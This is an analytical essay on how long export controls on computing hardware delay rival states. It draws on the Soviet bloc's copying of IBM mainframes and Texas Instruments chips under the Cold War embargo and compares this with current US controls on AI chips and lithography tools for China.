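# How long hardware chokepoints hold against determined states: the Soviet record and the export controls on AI chips

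## What a hardware chokepoint is and what it means for one to hold

A hardware chokepoint is a point in a supply chain where one or a few suppliers make a machine or component that others need and cannot quickly replace. A government with power over those suppliers can withhold the product from a rival state. The United States and its allies did this with computers and electronics during the Cold War, and they now do it with advanced chips and the machines that make them. Few people expect such a denial to be permanent against a rival with money, engineers and spies, so the important questions are how many years it delays the rival and how far ahead the denying side stays in the meantime.

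The term "chokepoint" covers more than hardware. Edward Fishman, whose book on economic warfare helped popularize it, describes chokepoints in a Goldman Sachs dialogue as areas that one country dominates and that have almost no substitutes. Axios' *It's one choke point after another in the global economy* (2026) counts sea straits, rare earths and the dollar alongside AI chips. Hardware differs from a strait, though, because a rival can eventually build its own.

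Analysts disagree about the current controls on China, sometimes while citing the same facts. In May 2025 RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) conceded that the controls were not an absolute barrier but argued that they had imposed costs that substantially slowed China. The same month, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025) argued that the controls were eroding America's own lead, and noted that Chinese firms were competing at every layer of the chip industry. Its example was SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, which made 7 nm chips and was reportedly close to 5 nm. (Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing, or process node, in nanometres; a smaller number means a newer and denser chip.) ITIF also put SMIC well behind the 2 nm of Taiwan's TSMC. SMIC can therefore be evidence for either side, depending on whether the measure is what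 it can make or how far it trails TSMC.

People also disagree about whether the Cold War embargo worked. From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan agreed through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee, which goods to deny the Soviet bloc. CoCom had no treaty, and its members settled the lists at meetings in Paris. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, write that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", but also recall how much the policy community of the time complained that it did not. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that the answer depends on the goal. CoCom did not stop the Soviet Union from becoming a military peer, but the West did keep a technological lead, and the embargo plausibly contributed to it.

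Today's controls first targeted individual Chinese firms, including the telecoms equipment makers ZTE and Huawei. Washington has since extended them to advanced AI chips, chip-design software and chipmaking equipment for China's whole industry, and relies on the Netherlands, Japan and others to withhold what their own firms make.

### How a chip is made, and where suppliers are few

Engineers draw a circuit with design software. A fabrication plant, or fab, builds the circuit up in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, machines lay down a thin film of material, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, print a pattern on it with light (lithography) and etch away what the pattern leaves exposed. After many such cycles, the wafer is cut into chips, and a packaging firm mounts them. AI chips are mounted right beside stacks of memory. The yield, or share of chips that work,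 largely determines what each working chip costs.

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2022) counted over 1,000 steps and about 300 materials in chip production, and more than 50 points at which a single region held over 65% of the world market. Many of those points would make poor chokepoints, because a chokepoint needs a product that is hard to make and hard to move across borders, as well as few sellers. Using market data from about 2021, Lin notes in *Beyond TSMC and EUV* that Japan had 88% of the market for wafer handlers, but these are fairly simple machines that five other countries, including China, also made. American firms had 96% of the market for design software. But software crosses borders more easily than machines do, and Chinese firms already design logic chips in quantity, so Lin doubts that design will be easy to control over the long run.

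Lithography fits the definition of a chokepoint best. Lithography machines print chip patterns with light, and shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for advanced work use light with a wavelength of 193 nm, and the immersion version focuses it further through a film of very pure water. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells them. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) reports that each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components and that ASML draws on some 5,100 suppliers. The same paper puts ASML's share of the immersion DUV market at 98.7%, while Lin's older data put it at 91%, with Japan's Nikon holding the rest. At Washington's urging, the Dutch government blocked an EUV sale to China in 2019, and no EUV machine has gone there since.

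A fab without EUV can reach about 7 nm with immersion DUV by printing one layer in several exposures, a technique called multipatterning. It can go further, but each extra exposure adds cost and must line up with the last, and alignment errors ruin chips. TrendForce (2025) relayed an investor estimate that SMIC's 5 nm wafers could cost up to 50% more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 33%. If TSMC's yield were twice as high, each working chip would cost SMIC three times as much. The estimate is second-hand and may be far off, but it shows how a fab can truthfully announce a 5 nm chip and still have few to sell.

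Other steps also depend on a few suppliers. In Lin's data, two Japanese firms, Screen and Tokyo Electron, supplied 96% of the machines that apply the light-sensitive coating, and two American firms supplied all of the tools for electrochemical coating. Etching is a weaker chokepoint because China's AMEC sells etching machines that TSMC uses at 7 and 5 nm, though not for the finest features. High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip, comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, according to MacroPolo, which rates China much stronger in packaging. A state that learns to make the processors may therefore still be short of memory for them.

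### Four dates on which a chokepoint can give way

People who disagree about whether a chokepoint has held are often judging it by different events. The earliest is usually the day the target obtains the product, by purchase, smuggling or theft. A smuggled mainframe can do one ministry's calculations, but it does not enable the ministry to make another.

The next stage is a working copy, a prototype or first unit that does what the original does, whatever its cost or reliability. A working copy is a poor guide to how soon commercial production will follow. ASML shipped what could be called pre-commercial EUV machines in 2006, but commercial chip production with its EUV tools began in 2019, thirteen years later, even though ASML was the inventor, had willing customers and faced no embargo. A follower may need less time because it knows that the machine can work and roughly how. Still, a Chinese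 prototype that prints a test pattern would not by itself end the EUV chokepoint.

Volume production, meaning output large and reliable enough for ordinary demand, is harder to date because it arrives by degrees. For example, the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), a secret assessment since released, found that the Soviet bloc's Ryad mainframes, patterned on IBM's, reached their first users seven to eight years after the IBM originals. Priority users had enough of them, but the assessment put the Soviets about four years further behind for everyone else, after allowing for quantity, quality and performance for the price.

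Small output also slows learning. Firms outside the communist countries shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected, on fragmentary evidence, that Soviet output was a hundred to a thousand times smaller. American makers attributed much of their high yield to volume, which quickly reveals what is spoiling the chips. Buying a foreign factory did not solve the Soviets' production problems. They ordered a complete plant from Japan for plated-wire memory, an early kind of computer memory, and took it over in Yerevan in December 1976, the same year the Japanese firm dropped the technology. The plant was rated at 120 million bits a year but made fewer than eight million in its first eighteen months, under 5% of its rated output for that period. The CIA attributed the shortfall to poor Soviet base metals, not to the Japanese equipment.

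Parity, the last of the four, means that the follower makes what the leader is making at that date, in comparable quality and number. By 1985 the Soviet Union had parity in no field of general-purpose computing. The CIA put the American lead at three years or more in internal memory and over ten years in high-performance magnetic storage.

The CIA measured these leads by counting the years between the first delivery of an American product and the first delivery of a functionally equivalent Soviet one. Outsiders can often find out both dates, but the method ignores quantity, as the analysts themselves pointed out, and the result depends on which products are paired. The Soviet SM-4 minicomputer, for example, trailed one of its possible American models, the PDP-11/40, by five years and another, the PDP-11/34A, by four. Whether two products are equivalent is also open to dispute, since two other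 Soviet minicomputers followed a Hewlett-Packard design but could not run Hewlett-Packard's software.

### The arithmetic of a moving frontier

A lag in years sounds like a fixed distance, but what it costs the follower depends on how fast the leader is moving. Suppose the leader's performance grows by a factor g each year, from a starting level P. After t years it stands at P × g^t. A follower with a lag of L years is delivering what the leader delivered L years before, P × g^(t−L). Divide the first by the second and the leader is ahead by

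g^L.

If performance doubles every two years, the traditional pace for chips, g is the square root of 2, or about 1.41. A lag of 4 years then puts the leader 4 times ahead. The CIA's lower figure for mainframes, a lag of seven to eight years, puts the leader 11 to 16 times ahead, and the higher figure, which adds four years, puts it 45 to 64 times ahead.

If the lag stays constant, so does the ratio between the leader's performance and the follower's, but the absolute gap widens. For example, if performance doubles every two years, a follower four years behind has 25 units when the leader has 100, a gap of 75. Two years later they have 50 and 200, a gap of 150. Tech Monitor reported that the vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences admitted that a fivefold increase in the electronics industry's capacity by 1995 would only hold the lag where it was.

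To catch up, the follower has to grow faster than the leader. If the leader grows by a factor of g each year, closing a lag of L years in T years requires the follower to grow by a factor of g^(1 + L/T) each year. If the leader grows 41% a year, closing a seven-year lag in ten years requires growth of about 80% a year.

The formula can also convert a measured gap into a lag. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) estimated that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and projected, from Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans, that the gap would reach seventeen times by 2027. If performance doubles every two years, a fivefold gap is a lag of 4.6 years and a seventeenfold gap is a lag of about 8. If it doubles every year, the lags are half as long, so anyone converting between gaps and lags needs to give the assumed pace. Real products also improve in jumps,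 and at different rates in speed, memory and energy use, so g^L is more useful for thinking about lags than for measuring them.

The ratio matters a lot where two states compete directly and the better machine wins, but not for a task of fixed size, such as guiding a missile. The follower can do that task L years after the leader, and the leader's further progress does not reduce that ability. The CIA believed in 1985 that the Soviets had enough computers for high-priority, low-volume military projects, while civilian industry went short. *Hard Then, Harder Now* takes this as a warning that a rival can trail for decades and remain dangerous, because inferior technology is often good enough.

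### When the holders let go

A denial can end without any of the four dates arriving. The suppliers' governments can relax it in part or stop enforcing it, as CoCom's members did for good when they disbanded the organization in 1994.

In December 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised sales to Chinese firms of Nvidia's H200, an AI chip from the Hopper generation, one generation behind the company's best. The deal gave the government 25% of the revenue. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) called the chip far more advanced than any Chinese competitor. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that companies had asked to ship 3.4 million AI chips to China and that the department had approved more than 879,000. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips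 Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reported that the approvals ran from December to May and included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba.

At first, fewer chips arrived than the US had approved. In mid-July the official in charge of the controls told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the third quarter, but Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that the company had stopped shipping them. The same week, Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) reported new American curbs on Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Whatever China gained from these sales required no engineering advance of its own, and the sales brought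 it no closer to making an equivalent chip.

Enforcement can also weaken a chokepoint by giving the target a reason to replace it. According to ASPI's *Bookshelf*, Fishman argues that chokepoints weaken over time and that restricted access to semiconductors has spurred Chinese innovation. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* gives this some support, reporting that Chinese toolmakers benefited as foreign suppliers cut back in China under the restrictions. How much that shortens a lag is a separate question, since a protected customer is less help to a toolmaker that cannot yet make the tool.

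### What the evidence is like

Much of what outsiders know about Soviet computing comes from intelligence assessments that relied on the Soviet bloc's own publications. The CIA warned that it had confirmed none of its Ryad-2 specifications on an actual machine and thought them too optimistic. Espionage records show what agents delivered and what their superiors claimed it was worth, which can differ greatly from what a factory managed to do with it. Studies of how technologies such as nuclear weapons spread show how much skill passes only between people who work together, but a chip industry must make millions of units where a bomb programme needs only a few. The embargo's own effect is hard to isolate because there is no Cold War without CoCom to compare with, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* regards Soviet economic inefficiency as perhaps the larger cause of the lag.

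The evidence on China is newer and less reliable than the evidence on the Soviet Union. Companies and governments on both sides have reasons to exaggerate or hide progress, and CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* discusses how posturing and misperception affect reports of Chinese lithography advances. Chip specifications are easier to find than production figures, but comparing specifications alone would be misleading. Epoch AI, a research group, found that Chinese chips were closing the gap on several measures of performance while manufacturing at scale remained a bottleneck. Forecasts have even less evidence behind them. Low and colleagues found few rigorous public forecasts, and one of those was a vaguely worded 2021 survey of seven experts. Forecasts about commercial EUV lithography also have only one past example to draw on, ASML.

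## How the Soviet bloc copied IBM's mainframes, 1964–1985

In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of mainframes of different sizes that all ran the same programs. A railway that outgrew its small machine could buy a larger one and keep its software. IBM delivered the first models in 1965 and had built more than 35,000 machines by 1970, according to Goodman (*Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, 1979). The Soviet Union had nothing comparable. Its many models could not share programs, and often neither could two computers of the same model, because users had altered them. The closest equivalent was the Ural series, which the engineer Bashir Rameev designed in Penza. Goodman doubted that Soviet plants had made even 1,000 Ural machines.

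Soviet planners decided to build a family of computers that would run IBM's programs. They called it Ryad, Russian for "row". Its official name was the Unified System, or ES, so the model names begin with those letters. The project is unusually well documented. The CIA followed it in classified reports, and *The Soviet Bloc's Unified System of Computers* (1978), by N. C. Davis and Seymour Goodman, reconstructs it from Soviet newspapers, sales brochures and RAND studies. Two of the engineers in charge also wrote memoirs, both published by the Russian Virtual Computer Museum. Victor Przhijalkovskiy, who designed the first Soviet model and was chief designer of the whole programme from 1977, wrote *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*. V. K. Levin, who led the pilot project in 1967, wrote *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers*.

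### Why the planners chose IBM

In 1966 the Ministry of Radio Industry, which ran most Soviet computer plants, ordered a pilot design for a line of compatible computers with speeds from 10,000 to a million operations a second. It first turned to Sergei Lebedev's Moscow institute, whose BESM-6 was the most powerful Soviet computer in production. Lebedev's staff were busy getting their own machines into use and doubted the value of compatibility. In comments written for Levin in 1967, Lebedev argued that large and small computers would solve different kinds of problems, so nobody would need to move programs between them. The ministry disliked his institute's report and gave Levin's design bureau six months to complete the pilot project.

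By then a commission under the academician A. A. Dorodnitsyn had already recommended IBM's architecture, meaning the instructions, data formats and connections that programmers deal with, not the circuits underneath. A machine with the same architecture could in principle run the enormous stock of programs that IBM and its customers had written, and the commission wanted that software. The Academy's Institute of Applied Mathematics added a technical reason when it found that programs for the 360 needed only a third to two-thirds as much memory as similar programs on the BESM-6. IBM also had to publish manuals for its customers worldwide, and Levin recalls Russian translations on sale in ordinary Soviet bookshops.

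The main challenge to the IBM design came in the late summer of 1969, when Rameev, then deputy chief designer for software, proposed switching to the British ICL System 4 or the German Siemens 4004. Both makers had licensed their design from the American firm RCA, and both machines closely resembled the 360. Rameev pointed out that the Soviet Union could buy these computers and that the Europeans were ready to help build them, whereas the American embargo ruled out help from IBM. A deputy minister, M. K. Sulim, backed him. Their opponents replied that the project had already produced many documents and international agreements based on the IBM design, and that IBM had far more software. Dorodnitsyn told officials around the same time that the Soviet stock of programs was roughly where the American one had been in 1960. In December 1969 the minister and the president of the Academy of Sciences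 decided to keep IBM's design, and both Rameev and Sulim left. Levin, who had a stake in the choice, plays the quarrel down as a dispute within a small circle about systems that hardly differed, and thinks the later decline of ICL and Siemens proved the choice right.

The CIA could only guess from outside at the reasons for copying IBM. Its *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) suggests that avoiding risk mattered even more than the software, because IBM and several imitators had already shown that the design would sell.

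Sources disagree on the date of the decision. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reported that a senior official of the Academy had leaked it about ten years earlier, while the official history placed it in December 1969. The memoirs put the recommendation in January 1967. Depending on the date used, the bloc took between three and eight years to go from decision to serial production. This range measures how long copying took, which is different from how far behind the copier was.

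### Six countries and seven models

In 1969 Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland joined the Soviet Union in a joint commission. Its chairman, M. E. Rakovsky, told the press that the project drew on 20,000 scientists and engineers and 300,000 technicians and workers at 70 plants. Engineers in Minsk designed the small ES-1020, those in Yerevan the ES-1030, and those at the new central institute in Moscow the large ES-1050 and ES-1060. East Germany took on the ES-1040, Hungary the tiny ES-1010 and Czechoslovakia the ES-1021. Bulgaria made ES-1020s and disk drives. Poland was supposed to make ES-1030s in quantity but had built only one prototype by 1975.

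Several partners had wanted other computers. Hungary adapted a French computer it already had a licence for. Czechoslovakia insisted on features of its own, and Goodman describes its machine as a political compromise that secured Czech participation. Neither model was fully compatible with the rest, which undercut the purpose of building a family of computers. Poland preferred its own line, which it built under a British licence.

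The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977) compared what the designers had promised for four of the models with what customers typically received.

| Model | Built in | Speed, planned (thousand operations a second) | Speed, actual | Memory, planned (thousand characters) | Memory, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-1010 | Hungary | 10 | 5–7 | 64 | 16 |
| ES-1020 | USSR, Bulgaria | 20 | 15–17 | 256 | 64 |
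| ES-1030 | USSR | 100 | 60–70 | 512 | 128 |
| ES-1040 | East Germany | 380 | 250–300 | 1,024 | 256 |

The models were 15% to 50% slower than planned, and every one came with only a quarter of the planned memory. Computers of the time stored data in tiny magnetic rings called cores. The designers had specified rings 0.6 mm across, but the CIA thought that production problems had forced the manufacturers to use 0.8 mm ones. Larger rings draw more power and give off more heat, which limits how many a machine can hold. The missing memory probably hurt more than the missing speed, because a program too large for the memory would not run at all until someone rewrote it.

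### Seven years, ten or twelve

The planners had planned to start production in 1970. Engineers tested the first ES-1020 in 1971, and the Minsk plant built a small batch, but within two months the machines were back at the plant for what Goodman's sources called "redesign". Serial production of the ES-1020 and ES-1030 began late in 1972. The partners showed the family in Moscow in May 1973, where Holland noted that very little of the equipment was working. The second generation, Ryad-2, followed IBM's System/370 of 1970–71. The first prototypes were built in 1976, and the first deliveries came in 1977 and 1978.

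Those dates give the lag of seven to eight years that the CIA reported in 1985 for both generations. The agency's earlier estimates differed. In 1980 it put the bloc about seven years behind in the mid-1970s. In 1977 it said that production had begun nearly ten years after that of comparable Western equipment, although the first deliveries, in 1965 and 1972, were only seven years apart. The 1977 report did not name the comparable equipment, but it assessed Soviet computing as a whole, including tape units that were about ten years behind and factories without modern test equipment. The 1985 assessment added four years for the same shortcomings, bringing the lag to eleven or twelve.

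The first-delivery figure also makes the bloc look better than it was because it is based on the earliest model, which was a poor one. By 1976 dissatisfied owners of ES-1020s were sending them back to be rebuilt as the improved ES-1022. The ES-1060, planned as the top model of the first family, reached production only in 1977, about ten years after IBM's large 360/75. It was so late that the partners moved it into Ryad-2.

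### The parts that held production back

Soviet plants made few suitable integrated circuits before 1973. Many were faulty, and military buyers took the best. Przhijalkovskiy adds that the chemical industry could not reliably supply the plastic that sealed the chips, so many failed in service, especially inside fan-cooled cabinets. Output of circuits rose quickly after 1973, as did production of the smaller Ryads.

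Assembly was also slow. Soviet workers hand-wired the back panels that connect a computer's circuit boards and inserted components into the boards by hand. Western manufacturers had machines for both jobs. Soviet workers tested assemblies with voltmeters and oscilloscopes, whereas most Western firms used computers.

Disk drives were a worse problem, because System/360 computing relied on fetching programs and data quickly from disk. Most Ryads had Bulgarian drives that held 7.25 megabytes, or imported ones that held 30. Ryad-2 needed drives of 100 megabytes or more. Dust got into the Bulgarian drives, and their metal parts expanded when the temperature changed. Bulgaria apparently never acquired the technology for the recording heads, the hardest component to make, and bought them from the West, some of them illegally.

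The ES-1050 and ES-1060 both overheated. IBM's Model 65 had reached speeds similar to the ES-1050's with an ordinary type of circuit, but the Soviets probably could not make that type fast enough. The ES-1050's designers instead used emitter-coupled logic, which switches very quickly but runs extremely hot. They mounted the chips on twelve-layer boards, though American designers typically used no more than four layers because each extra layer spoils more boards in manufacture. The CIA suspected that the Soviets had followed Western articles praising multilayer boards without noticing that Western engineers had become less enthusiastic about them. The ES-1050 was much slower than any American computer with the same type of circuit, and some units barely worked, or did not work at all, for long periods after installation. According to Przhijalkovskiy's figures, 87 were built.

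One Polish machine comes close to a controlled experiment on the effect of using American chips. Engineers in Wrocław designed the ES-1032 outside the official programme and used chips from Texas Instruments. Przhijalkovskiy says the Soviet equivalents of these chips performed about half as well. The Polish computer ran at 180,000 operations a second and fitted its processor, memory and channels into one cabinet. The Soviet ES-1033 ran at 200,000 but needed three cabinets and nearly twice the electrical power. Both machines had the same architecture, so the difference must come from the hardware, which included larger circuit boards and semiconductor memory in place of magnetic cores as well as the American chips. The Soviet military had banned foreign components that had no Soviet equivalent, and officials argued at the highest level before they let the Polish design into the ES family.

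The Ministry of Defence supervised the documentation of every Soviet Ryad and required the hardware to survive shocks of 15 times the force of gravity. Przhijalkovskiy thinks this made the machines heavier and more expensive for the civilian customers who bought at least 80% of them. Levin thinks military standards improved quality, but neither gives figures that would settle the matter.

### Copying the software

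The Soviet bloc chose to copy the IBM 360 because of its software, and it eventually got that software, but more slowly than planners expected. Programs that depended more directly on the hardware were harder to transfer.

The microcode was closest of all to the hardware. A computer carries out an instruction such as "add these numbers" as a series of small steps, each of which opens or closes particular paths in the circuitry. On most 360 models and most Ryads, a built-in program called microcode stored these steps. IBM had written its microcode for hybrid circuits, an intermediate stage between separate transistors and fully integrated chips. The Ryads used fully integrated chips, which were more modern but worked at different speeds, so IBM's steps no longer fitted the hardware. The CIA called IBM's microcode "practically useless" to the Soviets. Some evidence suggested that they had tried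 it anyway in the ES-1020, which might explain the early failures, but they ended up writing their own.

An operating system, the software that manages a computer's memory, disks and running programs, depends less on the circuits, and the Soviets could take over most of IBM's. But Western experts judged that the bloc took about as long to adapt it as IBM took to write it. Goodman says the same, though he and the CIA may have relied on the same experts. The CIA gave several reasons. Small differences in hardware caused countless small faults that each had to be found and corrected. Young programmers disliked the tedious work of translating someone else's code. Above all, the skill of fitting a large system together and testing it is hard to learn from manuals.

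The programmers also worked for some time without an IBM 360. According to Levin, they first got regular use of a suitable IBM computer in 1970, by travelling to East Germany, and the Moscow institute started up its own second-hand 360 only in 1971. The CIA believed that the Soviet Union had secretly obtained some 360s in the 1960s, but if so, the machines do not seem to have reached the people who needed them. The agency concluded that technical documents had helped the developers more than the machines had.

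In the 1970s few users got the benefit the planners had wanted. Many IBM applications needed more memory and disk space than a Ryad had, others assumed Western ways of doing business, and Hungarian users failed to run an IBM program on an ES-1020. Most customers converted programs they had written for the older Minsk-32. The operating system kept its English commands, so some operators worked with a dictionary beside them. By 1985, however, the CIA believed that the bloc was using most of the system software IBM had released before 1978. Levin's claim that early doubts about compatibility "evaporated" is therefore fair for the end of the period.

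### East Germany's better copy

The ES-1040 was the most successful Ryad. An unmodified IBM operating system loaded on it and ran applications without trouble. An American computer manufacturer examined the machine and found it highly reliable. It was also somewhat faster than the IBM 360/50, its nearest equivalent from 1965.

East Germany secretly obtained an IBM computer, or its main parts, in the late 1960s. Engineers dismantled it, measured the parts and analysed the circuits. In 1977 the CIA estimated that they had spent at least 7,000 man-years getting to production prototypes, equivalent to 1,400 people working for five years. At the time, the agency thought they had tried to duplicate IBM's physical layout and components as well as its architecture. Its analysts changed their minds in 1980, after one of the circuit boards was examined. The board did not seem to come from any Western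 model, the connectors were original and very well made, and the machine combined features that IBM had never put together in one computer. If the later assessment is right, much of the 7,000 man-years went into designing a new machine that behaved like IBM's.

That fits what Goodman says about the whole Ryad family. He and Davis had called Ryad effectively a reverse engineering of the 360, but a year later he wrote that nobody anywhere had reverse engineered a major computer system down to its components, and that the bloc had instead achieved a functional duplicate.

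The CIA attributed the East German success to experience in high-quality manufacturing and close contact with West German firms. Even so, the ES-1040, the best copy in the bloc, went into production only around the start of 1974, about nine years after the 360/50. By the end of 1975 the plant was making only about 100 a year, roughly half its capacity.

### Counting machines from outside

Soviet planners never published a production target for Ryad. In 1971 Rakovsky hinted that 12,000 to 15,000 machines would be available during the 1971–1975 five-year plan. The CIA estimated that the whole bloc had made about 1,700, or 11% to 14% of Rakovsky's figure, and that Soviet output had risen from 10 machines in 1971 to 700 in 1975. Goodman thought output might have been a third of the plan, which implies a target of about 5,000. Rakovsky may have exaggerated to promote the project.

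Przhijalkovskiy had access to the programme's own papers, and his numbers are lower still. His table gives 1,025 Soviet and Bulgarian machines up to 1975, whereas the CIA had credited the Soviet Union alone with 1,370. The agency explained in an appendix that American visitors to the Minsk plant had judged that it could make 400 to 500 computers a year. Analysts worked out the number of Ryads from that, assuming that Ryads would replace older models as those were phased out. The visitors could see the plant's capacity but not how many machines it finished and shipped, and the analysts warned that their figure for 1975 was tenuous.

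The CIA's estimates erred in both directions. The agency believed that the ES-1050 was still in development in 1975, by which time 20 had left the factory. It expected about 5,000 Ryads to be in use in the Soviet Union by 1980. By then Soviet and Bulgarian plants had made 6,220 and exported several hundred of them. The agency predicted accurately that the Soviets might make a small number of Ryad-2 machines by 1980, with few of the advanced features. They made 258, and machines shipped in late 1979 lacked virtual memory, the IBM 370's most important feature, which lets a program use disk space as if it were main memory.

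The intelligence was therefore reliable on orders of magnitude but much weaker on motives. The CIA wrote nothing about Rameev's revolt, and may not have known about it. Nor could it tell whether the designers of the ES-1050 had hardwired its control logic by choice or necessity. Agreement between the CIA and Western scholars is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because both read the same Soviet newspapers and brochures. The memoirs have the opposite bias, since both men were defending a large part of their careers, which makes their admissions more credible. Levin concedes that the machines' reliability "left much to be desired" and that the plants and institutes coordinated their work badly.

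### Who got the machines

A planned economy can give scarce machines to the users its planners consider most important, and the largest Ryad systems went to bodies such as the Central Statistical Directorate and the State Supply Committee. Ryad also had to compete for resources with specialised machines, including computers for missiles and aircraft, which had high priority. The CIA estimated that Ryad made up only 17% of the value of Soviet computer production in 1975. The agency expected fewer than 5% of the roughly 50,000 Soviet industrial enterprises to have a Ryad by 1980.

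This is why priority users could be well supplied even though the average lag was long, as the CIA found in 1985. But allocation cannot supply machines that nobody has managed to make. In 1977 the CIA thought that the Soviet military could not use Ryads for complex work such as command and control before the 1980s, because that work needed the larger models and better disks. Favoured users also got less than full value from the machines they had. Soviet installations ran their computers 11 or 12 hours a day, when Western operators thought 16 to 18 necessary to justify the cost, and they needed two and a half to three times as many staff per machine as Western ones.

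### The forecast of a growing lag

In 1980 the CIA predicted that the Soviet bloc would fall further behind. It expected the bloc to be using computers in the late 1980s that were comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, which would lengthen the lag from seven years to about fifteen.

Ryad-2 trailed IBM's 370 by about as much as Ryad-1 had trailed the 360, but the gap widened with Ryad-3. Its designers planned it in two halves. The first used chips of moderate density, and its machines, the ES-1036, ES-1046 and ES-1066, were ready in 1983 and 1984. The second needed gate arrays, which are dense chips with a standard grid of logic gates that the maker wires up differently for each purpose. A large computer needs several hundred types of gate array in small numbers, and the Soviet electronics industry saw no profit in making them. Most of the second half was never built. Przhijalkovskiy,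 who was in charge, writes that Ryad fell further behind IBM as a result.

The American firm Amdahl and Japan's Fujitsu began selling computers with gate arrays in 1976. The first Soviet computer to use them, the ES-1087, appeared twelve years later, in 1988. The plant in Penza that was supposed to produce it refused, saying it lacked money and equipment. This evidence suggests the CIA was right about the direction of the trend.

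The size of the forecast lag is harder to check. The forecast overstated the lag for the best machines, since the ES-1066 of 1984 ran at 5.5 million operations a second, about five times the speed of the ES-1060. But Soviet plants made only 408 ES-1066s between 1986 and 1990, compared with 1,979 of the ES-1036, which ran at 400,000 operations a second. Of the roughly 16,900 Ryads that Soviet and Bulgarian plants built up to 1990, almost 7,500 were first-family models or upgrades of them, with an architecture dating from 1964. Many of these must still have been running in the late 1980s, so a fifteen-year lag may not have been far off for the typical user.

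Przhijalkovskiy's institute could produce usable gate arrays only in 1993 and 1994, after most of its engineers had left. It built a single computer with them, the ES-1181, and tested it in 1995, a year after CoCom disbanded.

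## How Soviet industry copied Western chips

Ryad's designers could adopt IBM's architecture without copying its circuits, but they still needed chips, and most Soviet chips followed American designs. The copying had begun several years earlier with a small set of Texas Instruments chips.

An integrated circuit, or chip, puts several transistors and resistors on one piece of silicon. Texas Instruments announced its SN51 series in October 1961 and began mass production in 1962. Each of the six chips in the series did one small job, such as storing a single bit, and early ones cost over $400. CPU Shack's *Soviet's First Planar Integrated Circuits* quotes the historian Chris Miller on how the Soviets copied an SN51 chip. In Miller's account, the semiconductor specialist Boris Malin brought one home from a year of study in Pennsylvania. Alexander Shokin, the official in charge of Soviet microelectronics,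 looked at it under a microscope and gave Malin and his colleagues three months to copy it exactly.

Soviet engineers needed about seven years to get their copy of the SN51 into production. Malin's department at the research institute NII-35 (later Pulsar) spent 1962 to 1965 setting up a pilot line. A plant at Fryazino, near Moscow, began preparing in 1967 and started production in 1969. CPU Shack considers copying the SN51 the easy part. The time went into learning to make the chips in a factory, a process of more than 300 operations that 250 people had to learn from scratch. By 1970 several Soviet factories were making a newer and much more useful kind of logic chip, so the copy was out of date about a year after it reached production. Fryazino kept making it until 1991.

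The Micron plant, in the new town of Zelenograd, was quicker. By 1965 it was producing silicon chips with the process that Malin's institute had worked out. The Soviet lag in this kind of chip was therefore about three years or about seven, depending on the plant.

### Zelenograd and the two Americans

Shokin wanted research institutes, pilot plants and makers of special materials and machines in one place. A party and government decree of 8 August 1962 established such a centre at Zelenograd, outside Moscow. *The Zelenograd Center of Microelectronics* (Malashevich and Malashevich) puts the centre's workforce at 12,800 by the beginning of 1971. By 1976 the organisation that had grown out of it ran 39 enterprises in various cities and employed almost 80,000 people.

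Two American engineers contributed to the founding, though historians disagree about how much. Alfred Sarant and Joel Barr had belonged to the same Communist Party cell as Julius Rosenberg, whom the United States executed in 1953 for passing on atomic secrets. Both men disappeared in 1950, worked in Czechoslovakia, and moved to the Soviet Union around the end of 1955 under the names Filipp Staros and Iozef Berg. Staros ran a secret design bureau in Leningrad. Khrushchev visited it in May 1962 and saw a small control computer and a tiny radio. The decree followed three months later.

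In *The American connection to Soviet microelectronics*, Kuchment worked out who the two men were, largely from interviews with émigrés. He credits Staros with planning the whole centre. His main witness is Eric Firdman, a physicist who had worked under Staros and remembered a planning group of five to ten people to whom Khrushchev gave a free hand. Malashevich and Malashevich, who worked in Zelenograd themselves, say that the plan was Shokin's and that he used the Leningrad visit to win Khrushchev over. They quote I. N. Bukreev, the director of one of the first institutes, who recalled Staros coming to his Zelenograd office only three or four times. The introduction to the Computer History Museum's *Shokin, Alexander oral history* also gives Shokin a major role, but the interview is with his son. Each side is defending its own people. Staros had hoped to become director of the centre, but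 he lost his post as deputy in 1964 or early 1965.

Whether or not Sarant (known in the Soviet Union as Staros) planned Zelenograd, he cannot have brought American chip-making skills with him. He left the United States eight years before anyone there made an integrated circuit, and he kept up with the field by reading American journals. He could still give practical help with simpler technology. His bureau trained specialists for the new institutes, and in 1963 it gave Bukreev's institute four machines for laying down thin films of material. Bukreev thought the machines saved his institute two or three years, which is easier to believe because he is otherwise dismissive of Staros.

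### What a microscope shows and what it leaves out

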